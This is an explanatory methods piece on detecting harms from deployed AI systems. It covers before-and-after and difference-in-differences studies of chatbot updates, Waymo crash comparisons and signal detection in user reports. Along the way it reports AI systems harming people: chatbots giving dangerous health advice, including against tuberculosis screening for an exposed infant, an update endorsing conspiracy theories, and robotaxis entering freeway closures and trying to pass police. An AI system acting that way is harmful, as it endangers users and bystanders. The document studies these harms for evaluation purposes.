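Companies make most changes to AI systems without running an experiment. They may update a chatbot for everybody at once, or launch a feature in some countries before others. Outsiders can still compare what happened before and after the change, or in places with and without it, using posts, reviews or chat histories that users share. But exposure to the change wasn't randomly assigned, so they have to rule out confounding through argument and indirect checks.

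### Before and after an update

In February 2023, an update to the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less flattering. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum.

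Such large and sudden increases are hard to explain without the updates. But they don't show how many users were upset, because an update may bring unhappy people to a forum without changing how most users feel. OpenAI also advertised GPT-5 in advance, so some of the "before" posts may have been reactions to it.

The distress may also have come from the switch itself. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". A person who first opened ChatGPT a week later had not lost an earlier version. Following existing users through an update measures the combined effect of getting the new version and losing the old one, and the company needs to know which caused the distress before deciding what to do.

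App reviews allow the same comparison for every version of a product. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, linked 210,840 Google Play reviews of the chatbot app Character AI to the version available when each person wrote. They compared each version's average star rating with the previous version's and called any change of more than 0.3 stars a "shock". Ratings rose and fell repeatedly, and the falls were often larger than the rises.

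The average change between consecutive versions was about 0.3 stars, so a "shock" is only a larger-than-average change, and some shocks could be due to chance. About a quarter of the reviews gave one or two stars, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 1.5. If two identical versions had 100 reviews each, the standard error of the difference between their average ratings would be 1.5 × √(2/100), or 0.21, and they would produce a "shock" about 16% of the time. With 2,000 reviews each, they almost never would.

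A real fall in ratings could still have causes other than the update. Munira and Manikonda say they can't fully separate a version's effects from outside events. They also did not follow individual users, so different people may have written the later reviews.

The researchers also searched for complaints without a predefined list, using software to group negative reviews by similarity. The themes included content filters, login failures, advertisements and worse conversations. The company's support staff would already know about most of these. The more worrying phrases, such as "high chance becoming addicted", came from a search for reviews containing the word "mental", so the researchers had partly named that harm beforehand. They also did not compare these phrases between versions, so they can't attribute psychological harm to any update.

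### The same people under two versions

A *within-user comparison* follows people who used both versions. Anything stable about a person, such as age or a chronic illness, affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their full chat histories. A Google language model scored the replies in 15,555 health conversations from 1 (most dangerous) to 7 (safest). A conversation counted as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less.

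In 14,420 of these conversations, a single major model had written all the replies. The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, including from 10.9% to 28.9% in India and from 4.6% to 30.4% in Nigeria. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though few conversations used that model. Among 240 people who had taken health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the judge flagged 19.0% of conversations with GPT-5 and 27.8% of those with GPT-5.1. This makes it less likely that the rise came only from ChatGPT's early users asking safer questions than its later ones.

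That makes it unlikely that GPT-5.1 looked worse only because it had sicker users. But newer models serve later conversations, so changes in the same users over time could still explain the result. Someone's illness may have worsened, or they may have come to trust ChatGPT with more serious questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of timing.

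The scoring rule could also contribute. Suppose each reply has a 3% chance of scoring 3 or less. A conversation with 5 replies then has a 14% chance of counting as high-risk, and one with 10 replies has a 26% chance. If GPT-5.1 kept people talking longer, the high-risk share would rise even if the replies were no worse. Users would still receive more bad advice, but the remedy would be different.

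Even following the same people doesn't help if the researchers pool their conversations. Suppose Ana asks about serious symptoms and the judge flags 40% of her conversations as high-risk with either model, while Ben asks about vitamins and it flags 10% of his. Ana has 10 conversations with GPT-5 and 30 with GPT-5.1, and Ben has 30 and 10. Their combined high-risk share is 17.5% with GPT-5 and 32.5% with GPT-5.1, although neither person's rate changed. Calculating each person's difference first and then averaging the differences avoids this problem. The paper does not make clear which method produced the figures for the 240 users.

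The researchers recruited only active ChatGPT users, between December 2025 and February 2026, so the sample also leaves out people who had stopped using it. This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each give bad advice to 30% of their users, and half of the users who get bad advice eventually leave. Of 1,000 people who used the old model, 300 got bad advice and 150 of them left. A researcher recruiting today would find bad advice in the histories of 150 of the remaining 850, or about 18%. If nobody has yet had time to leave the new model, the researcher would find 30% there, and the new model would look much worse even though both gave bad advice at the same rate.

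Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. That claim is suitably modest, but it concerns a language model's ratings, not anyone's health. Those ratings were also made without what users had revealed in earlier conversations. When that history was included, the model's rating changed to high-risk for about a quarter of the conversations it had first rated low-risk.

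The researchers chose which harm to study, unsafe health advice, before they compared any models. Unexpectedly, newer models did worse. One researcher also read 128 high-risk conversations without fixed categories and found, for example, a reply advising against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the disease. The person at risk in that case was the infant, who had never used ChatGPT. This finding came from reading the conversations, not from comparing models.

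### Difference-in-differences

To separate an update from everything else that happened at the time, researchers need a comparison group that didn't get it. Suppose a company updates its chatbot in Canada but not in Australia, and surveys users in both countries about their sleep. With invented numbers:

| Share sleeping badly | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (updated) | 20% | 27% | +7 points |
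| Australia (not updated) | 30% | 33% | +3 points |

Comparing the countries after the update makes it look beneficial, since Canadians sleep better by 6 points. Comparing Canada before and after makes it look harmful by 7 points. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

effect = [Y(updated, after) − Y(updated, before)] − [Y(not updated, after) − Y(not updated, before)]

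where each Y is a group's average outcome. Here the estimate is 7 − 3 = 4 points of harm.

Australians slept worse all along, but this doesn't matter because each country's starting level cancels out. Canada's change is the effect of the update plus whatever change would have happened anyway. Subtracting Australia's change therefore leaves

effect of the update + (Canada's change without the update − Australia's change)

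The *parallel trends* assumption is that the part in brackets is zero, meaning that both countries would have changed by the same amount without the update. As *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains, nobody can test this directly, because nobody can observe Canada after March without the update it got that month. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists two further assumptions. People must not react to the change before it happens, as ChatGPT's users may have done with GPT-5, and one group's update must not affect the other group.

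The answer can also depend on the scale. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that trends that are parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another. Suppose Canada's share had risen from 20% to only 22.5%. Australia's share rose by 3 points, and on that basis we might have expected 23% in Canada, so the update looks slightly helpful. But Australia's 3-point rise was also an increase of a tenth, and the same proportional increase would have taken Canada to 22%, so the update looks slightly harmful. Small effects estimated from groups with different starting levels therefore deserve suspicion.

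The design can handle some kinds of self-selection. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that was adopting AI coding tools. Before they started using the tools, early adopters were already submitting nearly two standard deviations more code changes than their colleagues. Comparing users with non-users would have attributed that gap to the tools. The researchers instead compared the change in each developer's output after starting with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept growing with use.

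Comparing how outcomes change over time in different groups works if people choose a system because of lasting traits, but it can fail if they choose because of something temporary. People who download a companion app when they are unusually lonely will probably be less lonely later, whatever the app does, and their recovery could hide harm from the app. In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) work out which ways of choosing are compatible with parallel trends and what else researchers must then assume about how outcomes vary over time.

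He and colleagues also found a problem that the company's target did not measure. Each code reviewer had about twice as many changes to check, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The researchers had planned to study code review, but a manager tracking only the number of finished changes would have missed this. The extra reviewing may also have slowed colleagues who didn't use AI, which would mean that AI use affected the comparison group too.

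### A late launch in Australia

In October 2023, the petition website Change.org launched a tool in the United States, Britain and Canada that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. Australia got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used the delay for a difference-in-differences analysis of 279,131 petitions. Change.org staff confirmed the dates, and the paper attributes the delay to internal logistics. If the company had held the tool back because of some problem with Australian petitions, Australia would have been a poor comparison.

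The tool changed how people wrote. The median petition, 110 words before the tool, grew by 54 words, and its vocabulary became more varied. Petitions also became about 23% more similar in meaning, by one measure. But they were no more successful. The share receiving a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to +1.3.

The share reaching 10 signatures fell by 5.3 points, but the strength of the evidence depends on how one calculates the margin of error. Allowing for shocks that hit every country in the same month gives p = 0.001. Allowing for lasting shocks to individual countries gives p = 0.07, though four countries are too few to do this reliably. One possible shock was Australia's national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the comparison. If the campaign made Australians keener to sign petitions, the other three countries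 would seem to have fallen behind even if the tool did nothing. Corpus and colleagues got similar results when they used a weighted mixture of Australia, New Zealand and India as the comparison, which is slightly reassuring. An event like this could hardly explain the change in wording, which was very large, but the fall in signatures is much less certain.

Australians could already use ChatGPT to write petitions before they got the tool. In the last full week before it arrived, the researchers' detector flagged 28% of Australian petitions as AI-written, compared with 68% in the other countries. The study therefore measures the effect of adding this tool where people already had other AI, and it is weaker evidence about AI-written petitions in general.

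The researchers also looked at people who had written two petitions. Among those who got the tool in between, the share receiving a comment fell from 40.5% for the first petition to 35.7% for the second. People who wrote both petitions without the tool also did worse the second time, and their decline was about two-thirds as large in log-odds. The remaining third was well within the range of chance. Comparing only the tool users' first and second petitions would have meant attributing the whole decline to the tool.

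Corpus and colleagues registered their main questions, about wording and success, before the analysis and added the measurement of similarity later. They also noticed that American spelling and vocabulary became more common in British, Canadian and Australian petitions once people there had the tool. Whether that counts as a harm is debatable, but a list of risks for a petition-writing tool would probably omit it. They suggest three reasons why better-written petitions were no more successful, including that people may put less effort into promoting a petition they didn't write.

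### One chatbot switches and four do not

Sending the same questions to several chatbots avoids the problem of people choosing which system they use. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by American presidents from −5 (very harmful to the country) to +5 (very beneficial). He asked the questions through the ordinary chat interfaces twice a day for 30 days, starting on 13 September 2026.

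On 27 September, the French company Mistral moved his account to a new interface. The main visible change was that "incognito mode" became "Temporary chat". But the average size of Mistral's scores, ignoring sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, so the chatbot had become more moderate in both directions. Its stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale, and its comments on the presidents' actions became almost three times as long.

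The other four configurations had the same news and questions, so neither is likely to have caused Mistral's fall. Vasilyev did not calculate a difference-in-differences, but the published averages allow a rough one. Claude Opus 5, at its "high" setting, averaged about 2.53 in the 14 days before Mistral's switch and 2.81 afterwards. The estimate is (2.50 − 3.20) − (2.81 − 2.53), or about −0.98, which is larger than Mistral's own fall of 0.70.

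That extra 0.28 is misleading because Opus 5's scores moved sharply towards zero on five days before Mistral's switch, for reasons Vasilyev could not discover. Without those days, Opus 5 hardly changed and the estimate is about −0.70. Claude Sonnet 5 also behaved differently on six days, when it reported a later knowledge cutoff date. Of the five configurations, only Google's Gemini showed no change that he could identify. People who compare commercial chatbots can't assume that the ones with no known changes stayed the same.

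The switch probably still explains Mistral's change. The change began on the same day as the switch and lasted for the rest of the month, and Mistral's confidence was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before. It remains unknown whether the cause was a new model, new instructions or something else in the service. Mistral was moving accounts in phases, so asking the same questions on the same day from an account it had moved and one it hadn't would have provided stronger evidence.

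Of the four main studies here, Vasilyev's came closest to detecting something it wasn't designed to detect. He wanted to know how stable chatbots' judgments are, and he found three changes in the services without knowing beforehand that any would occur. He had picked out Opus 5's unusual days after seeing the data, so he also tested a split on a date he hadn't chosen, the release of its successor on 22 September. 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. But he had decided in advance to collect scores, confidence and comments, and none of these shows whether a user came to harm.

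### Looking for effects that should not exist

Parallel trends can't be tested directly, but researchers can apply the same method where the true effect must be zero, such as at a *placebo date* on which nothing happened. Corpus and colleagues pretended that Change.org had launched its tool on 1 October 2022, a year early, so that any seasonal pattern would show up again. They found no significant effects on wording or success.

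In the sleep example, suppose the company had also surveyed users a year earlier and found that bad sleep had risen by 3 points in Canada and 1 point in Australia. The placebo estimate would be 2 points of harm, although there was no update in that period. So 2 of the 4 points found later might reflect a difference in trends that predates the update.

Passing such a test is only mildly reassuring. A small study may find no significant placebo effect because it has too little data to detect one. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) therefore advises researchers to report how large a divergence their test could have found, and how well their conclusion would hold if trends were not quite parallel. A placebo test for 2022 also can't detect the effect of a one-off event in 2023, such as the Australian referendum.

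Researchers can also check a *negative control outcome*, which the system could not plausibly affect. Suppose users of companion app A have more hospital visits for anxiety than users of app B. If they also have more visits for broken bones, they may be more willing to go to hospital. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* stresses that the control must share the hidden causes researchers are worried about, as broken bones would here. For the ChatGPT health study, a good control would be the seriousness of each user's opening message, which they write before the model replies. If people opened with more serious problems when using GPT-5.1, the rise in high-risk conversations might have little to do with the model.

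These checks can mislead in both directions. *Negative controls* warns that a reassuring result may come from two biases that cancel. For example, app A's users might be clumsier but more reluctant to see a doctor, so the two groups have equal numbers of recorded fractures.

Negative controls could be especially useful in a search through thousands of outcomes. If 50 outcomes that a chatbot can't affect typically differ by 10% between its users and a rival's, a 10% difference in anything else is no reason for alarm. But choosing those 50 outcomes requires some idea of how the chatbot could cause harm. An investigator who didn't know that people were falling down stairs while reading the chatbot's replies might choose broken bones as a control and dismiss a real increase as bias.

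## Driverless cars as a test of comparing companies

If the harm done by different companies' AI systems can be compared anywhere, it should be possible with driverless cars. A car crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report, whereas a chatbot user who comes to harm may never tell the company. Since 2021, companies in the United States have also had to report crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure.

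### What the federal order records

NHTSA's Standing General Order applies to cars that drive themselves and to cars whose software assists a human driver. It requires companies to report even collisions so slight that few people would call the police. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calculates that 45% of the crashes it reports involved a change in speed of less than 1 mile per hour. Companies must report a crash even if nobody had foreseen that kind of crash and nobody knows its cause.

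Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that such reports are useful for spotting problems but can't by themselves show which company is safer. Early reports may be incomplete or unverified, and some companies can find out more about a crash than others. A company with more cars on the road will also have more to report. Several reports may describe the same crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, started with 3,031 reports of crashes on public roads and found only 2,668 separate incidents. (ADS stands for automated driving system.)

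Companies also choose where to drive. A company that keeps to wide, dry suburban streets should have fewer crashes than an equally good rival in a crowded, rainy city. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem with California's older reports on "disengagements", the moments when a test car's automated driving switches off. Developers picked their own routes and test strategies, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) never meant the reports to be used to compare companies.

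Companies also fill in the form differently, which can make comparisons misleading. When a Waymo car has no driver, Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, entered a remote operator instead. Jang found that a search for "None" in the 2021–2024 records returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Including remote operators adds 120 crashes, all from other companies. Someone who searched only for "None" could easily conclude that Waymo had almost all the driverless crashes in the country.

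### Estimating the missing miles

The order does not collect mileage, and only a few companies publish it. Waymo does, but outsiders may still have to estimate how far its cars drove in a given period. Jang (2026) had to do this in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, which examines how insurers might set prices for driverless cars. The paper counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. Waymo had published a total of 170.7 million miles up to the end of 2025 and announced its 200 millionth mile in February 2026. From these figures, Jang estimated that the cars drove about 116 million miles in the period, which gives 5.6 crashes per million miles.

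The paper also considers a range of 100 to 130 million miles and gives rates of 6.3 to 4.8 crashes per million miles. Dividing 648 crashes by those mileages gives 6.5 and 5.0, so the published range may come from an earlier crash count. Either way, the highest rate is about 30% above the lowest. A rival with 5.6 crashes per million miles could look safer or more dangerous than Waymo, depending on which mileage is right.

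The estimates for individual cities are even less certain. Jang's range from 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin, which makes Austin look three and a half times as dangerous. But Jang divided the 116 million miles according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025, which gives too few miles to a city where service is growing fast. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 10.7 million miles in Austin by then and 21.1 million by June 2026. If they covered the extra miles at a steady pace, they drove about 7 million between January and April. Jang allots Austin only 7.3 million for the full eleven months, so much of the city's apparent danger probably comes from underestimating its mileage.

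Comparing software versions is even harder. The crash reports include the software version, but Jang found only three version names among the 648 crashes, and about 99% of the crashes had the same one. Waymo could compare each update with the one before it, but outsiders can't do this with the public records.

### Waymo against human drivers

Because few companies publish mileage, most studies compare driverless cars with human drivers, who serve as the no-AI comparison group. Waymo's cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo says they were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes (82% fewer) than average human drivers would have been over that distance, counting all such crashes regardless of fault.

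Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. The calculation works roughly like this:

1. Take the crashes that police recorded in the places where Waymo operates, keeping only comparable vehicles and roads.
2. Divide by state estimates of how far people drove those vehicles on those roads.
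3. Multiply this rate by Waymo's mileage to get the number of crashes human drivers would have had.
4. Compare that number with the crashes Waymo reported under the federal order.

If the 841 avoided crashes are 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and Waymo had about 185. For serious injuries, Waymo reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 58 expected and 3 observed. Chance matters more with only 3 crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

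The benchmark has to use the same definition of a crash for driverless cars and human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers used federal reports for driverless cars and police records for human drivers, so they first had to judge which driverless crashes were serious enough to report to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If the researchers had skipped this step and found 5.6 reported crashes per million miles, as in Jang's later data, Waymo's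 crash rate would have looked 38% higher than that of human drivers.

Judging which crashes count is partly a matter of opinion. Jang applied a similar written test to the crashes IIHS had examined and found 26.8% at least possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, the reduction would still be large, at 61% instead of 68%. The results also varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where IIHS had little data. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that San Francisco's smaller gap may reflect inconsistent standards for what people report to the police.

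Empty cars also lower injury figures. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's crash-type study happened with no passenger on board. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 44% of those with a passenger in the driverless car and 14% of those without. Assuming Waymo's crashes follow the same pattern, it would have had about 56% more injury crashes if crashes involving its empty cars had hurt people as often as those involving occupied ones. Its 82% reduction would then be about 72%. The lower figure is a better guide to how well the software drives, though having no driver to injure is a real advantage of a driverless taxi.

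None of this seems likely to reverse the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less than people do in most of these places. Comparing one driverless company with another is much harder, because both may have few serious crashes. Suppose company A has Waymo's crash rate and company B has twice that. Using the formula in "Searching thousands of outcomes for a harm nobody named", we can work out how far each would have to drive for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

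| Outcome | Company A's crashes per million miles | Miles each company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash reported to NHTSA | 5.6 | 4 million |
| Crash with an injury | 0.68 | 35 million |
| Crash with a serious injury | 0.011 | about 2 billion |

A new company could drive 4 million miles fairly soon, but nearly half of the crashes in its comparison might be barely noticeable bumps. Companies probably also differ most in how they record these crashes. In June 2025, Waymo refocused its safety website on serious injuries, airbag deployments and crashes with any reported injury. This makes the comparison with human drivers fairer but leaves fewer events for comparing companies.

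### Comparing kinds of crash instead of rates

Jang's crash-type study avoids the need for mileage by asking a different question. Once a crash has happened, how likely is it to be of a particular type? If a fleet drives M miles and has rₖ crashes of type k per mile, that type's share of all its crashes is

rₖM / (r₁M + r₂M + …) = rₖ / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

The miles cancel, so the comparison can include every company that files reports, even one that keeps its mileage secret.

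The overall crash rate also cancels out, so a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. A type's share can also rise because other crashes became rarer. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 10 rear-end crashes and 10 others, while a driverless fleet has 10 rear-end crashes and 2 others. Rear-end crashes make up 50% of the human total and 83% of the fleet's, but they are equally common per mile.

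Jang had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the companies' written descriptions of driverless crashes and assign each crash to a type used in NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. The main comparison covered 2021 to 2024. Jang used two alternative methods to remove minor crashes. One kept only crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, and the other kept only crashes where the model judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang counted a difference only if it appeared with both methods and with several variations in the definitions and weighting.

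Two differences passed. The share of driverless-car crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers, and the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The first result is firmer, because the model tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. It also agrees with IIHS, which found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile. The turning result depends more on whether the model labeled crashes correctly from their descriptions.

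Both differences favour driverless cars. The most alarming result was a false signal. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes made up a share 10.3 times as large as among human drivers. But companies often tow a driverless car that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes the driverless car was the only one towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the comparison. More data would not have removed the false signal, because towing meant something different for the two groups.

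In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as the reverse. Among human-driven vehicles the ratio is one to one, since every such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind. The difference could mean that driverless cars are unusually good at avoiding the vehicle ahead, or that they brake so abruptly that people hit them. Jang thinks the data do not show a braking problem, because driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when a rear-end crash happened. This is only mildly reassuring, because a car that brakes too hard may still be moving when someone hits it.

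Relying on the companies' descriptions is also risky. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model's reading of the company's account matched this in only 7. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. An investigator searching company-written text for unexpected harms could easily miss a fault that the company had blamed on someone else.

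The study doesn't show much about differences between companies either, because Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes in the main comparison, even with the remotely supervised cars included.

### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while debris was cleared. The DMV barred the company from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. A DMV spokesperson said Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

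The second incident became widely known because someone in the front row of stopped traffic filmed it. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the video had more than 3.3 million views by 17 November and that the highway patrol confirmed what it showed. The Associated Press gives the DMV's account of the construction closure but does not explain how the department learned of it.

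Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May after similar construction-zone incidents. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, and it resumed the rides later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV said the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Officials were in effect comparing Waymo's driving before and after the fix, and they concluded that the fix had not worked. They did not need a crash rate because a working fix should have prevented such entries.

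Neither incident involved a crash, so comparing crash rates or the mix of crash types would not have revealed them. Even if some of the entries had injured someone, the headline figures would barely have changed. If there had been 20 entries and 2 had caused injuries, Waymo's injury crashes would have risen from about 185 to 187, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%. The IIHS study could not have helped because its data end in December 2024, before Waymo expanded onto freeways in 2025.

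The crash comparisons may still be right, and the ban may have been a mistake. Waymo's cars could crash less often than human drivers and still be unusually likely to drive into a group of road workers. They could also be safer on freeways overall, in which case banning them would cause injuries if passengers switched to cars with human drivers. Settling this would require a crash rate for freeways alone, based on enough miles to include rare disasters.

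A comparison that measured a different outcome could have revealed the construction-zone problem. Waymo could count how often its cars enter a closed road, divide by the number of closures they encounter, and compare the rates across software versions. The three cars at Burlingame would be closer to one event than to three, because they made the same mistake at the same closure. A human benchmark would also be hard to find, because drivers who stray into a closed lane and leave again are seldom recorded.

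Counting how often cars enter closed roads is easy to suggest now that the problem is known. To find such problems earlier, a company could log every time police, road workers or its own remote staff had to intervene, whatever the reason. If a new software version needed more interventions per mile than the old one on similar roads, the company would know to investigate before anyone had thought of construction zones or been hurt.

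## Reports of harm, and who holds the counts needed to read them

People can report whatever strikes them as wrong, which makes reports the simplest way to find a harm that nobody named. Whoever filmed the Waymo trying to get around police cars on Interstate 280, for example, didn't need a list of possible harms. But to interpret a count of reports about an AI system, an investigator needs to know how many people use it, and often only the company knows that.

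### What reports can reveal

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* argues that users notice problems developers miss because users know their own work and lives. After the GPT-4o update ("Live experiments run by AI companies"), people posted that ChatGPT had become worse at quantitative tasks and was endorsing conspiracy theories. Others tested it by provoking absurd or dangerous answers. But social media mostly spreads problems that make good posts, and hardly anyone would share a screenshot of a chatbot that had become slightly vaguer about drug doses.

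The paper proposes permanent reporting channels, each for one AI system. Anyone the system affects could submit a report, and whoever runs the channel would combine the reports over time and act on patterns. For example, a hospital might learn that its AI scribe keeps making mistakes in notes about pregnancy complications and warn its maternity doctors. In June 2025, the researchers knew of no such channel in mainstream use for AI.

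### Finding signals without exposure data

Drug regulators have long worked with reports of this kind. The main difficulty, according to *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026), is that the databases cover only people who took a drug and had a problem, and contain little information about how many others took it. Regulators therefore compare each drug with the others in the database, looking for *disproportionality*, which means that a type of harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others.

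Suppose a regulator collects 1,200 reports about chatbots:

| | Delusions | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Other chatbots | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* divides one share by the other:

(30/200) / (50/1,000) = 15% / 5% = 3

Delusions make up three times as large a share of the reports about X as of the other reports. If the reports are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 2.0 to 4.6. The *reporting odds ratio* compares delusions with other problems instead of with all reports, and gives (30/170) / (50/950), or about 3.4. Many newer methods start from an expected count. X has a sixth of all the reports, so if delusions were unrelated to the choice of chatbot, about 13 of the 80 reports of delusions should be about X, compared with the actual 30.

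These calculations don't require the number of users, but like Jang's comparison of crash types, they can't show whether the harm itself is more common. If X has 60 million users and the other chatbots have 100 million between them, both have 0.5 reports of delusions per million users, and the ratio is 3 only because X's users report other problems less often.

Publicity can also distort the ratio. Suppose a newspaper describes a man whose delusions grew while he talked to X, and 30 more of X's users recognise their own experience and report it. All 30 may be telling the truth. The ratio rises to (60/230) / (50/1,000), or 5.2, although X hasn't changed. The new reports can also lower the ratios for other harms. If 40 of X's original 200 reports concerned dangerous medical advice, compared with 100 of the other 1,000, the ratio for such advice was 2. The 30 new reports reduce it to 1.7.

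If the article had been about chatbots in general and had doubled the reports of delusions for all of them, the ratio would have moved much less, from 3 to 2.7. Publicity distorts the ratio most when it names one product. An investigator can partly guard against this by checking whether the signal appears in reports that arrived before the article.

### Testing whether one group reports too much

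A regulator who knows who uses a system can look for groups that it may be harming. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Jessica Dai and her colleagues at Berkeley test whether any group of users sends in far more than its share of the reports. Someone has to define the groups, such as every combination of age and sex, and find out what share of users belongs to each, but they don't have to guess which group is being harmed.

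One version of the test works by betting, as in "Checking results continuously and finding harm confined to a few users". Suppose women over 65 are 10% of users, and the regulator wants to know whether they send more than 15% of reports, which is 1.5 times their share of users. The bet gains money on each report from the group and loses money on every other report, at odds that are fair if exactly 15% of reports come from the group. The test adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on false alarms, it flags a group when the money bet on that group has grown 290-fold (29/0.1).

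A flagged group may simply be quicker to complain. Dai and colleagues therefore set out what the regulator has to assume:

relative risk = (share of reports / share of users) / (the group's reports per harm / everyone's reports per harm)

If a group sends 1.75 times as many reports as expected for its size, and files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as everyone else, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average. If it might file up to twice as many per harm, the lower limit falls to 0.875 times the average, so the group may not be at higher risk.

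A second formula estimates what share of the group came to harm. It requires knowing how often harmed and unharmed members of the group send reports, relative to the average person. If harmed members report at twice the average rate and unharmed members at the average rate, a group that sends 1.5 times as many reports as its size would predict has a harm rate of 50%. That would be alarming, but neither reporting rate can be calculated from the reports alone.

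The researchers tried the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports in the order they reached the national vaccine database in 2021 and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They set the betting test to flag any group with more than twice its share of reports. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Studies later confirmed that young men were the worst affected.

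The researchers had already selected the reports that mentioned myocarditis, so the test identified who was at risk but not the harm itself. They suggest that doctors' published case studies could have raised the suspicion of myocarditis. A regulator could instead run the test on every side effect. For 1,000 side effects, the threshold for an alarm would rise from 290 to 290,000. But the test statistic grows exponentially when a group is overrepresented, so an alarm would take only a little over twice as many reports.

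The second trial used 2019 mortgage data, in which journalists had already found racial disparities. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The data covered about 183,000 refused applicants at three large lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. No reporting system existed, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. The table gives the betting test's results, averaged over 100 random orderings of the reports. "True risk" is how often members of the first group flagged suffered the harm, relative to the average applicant.

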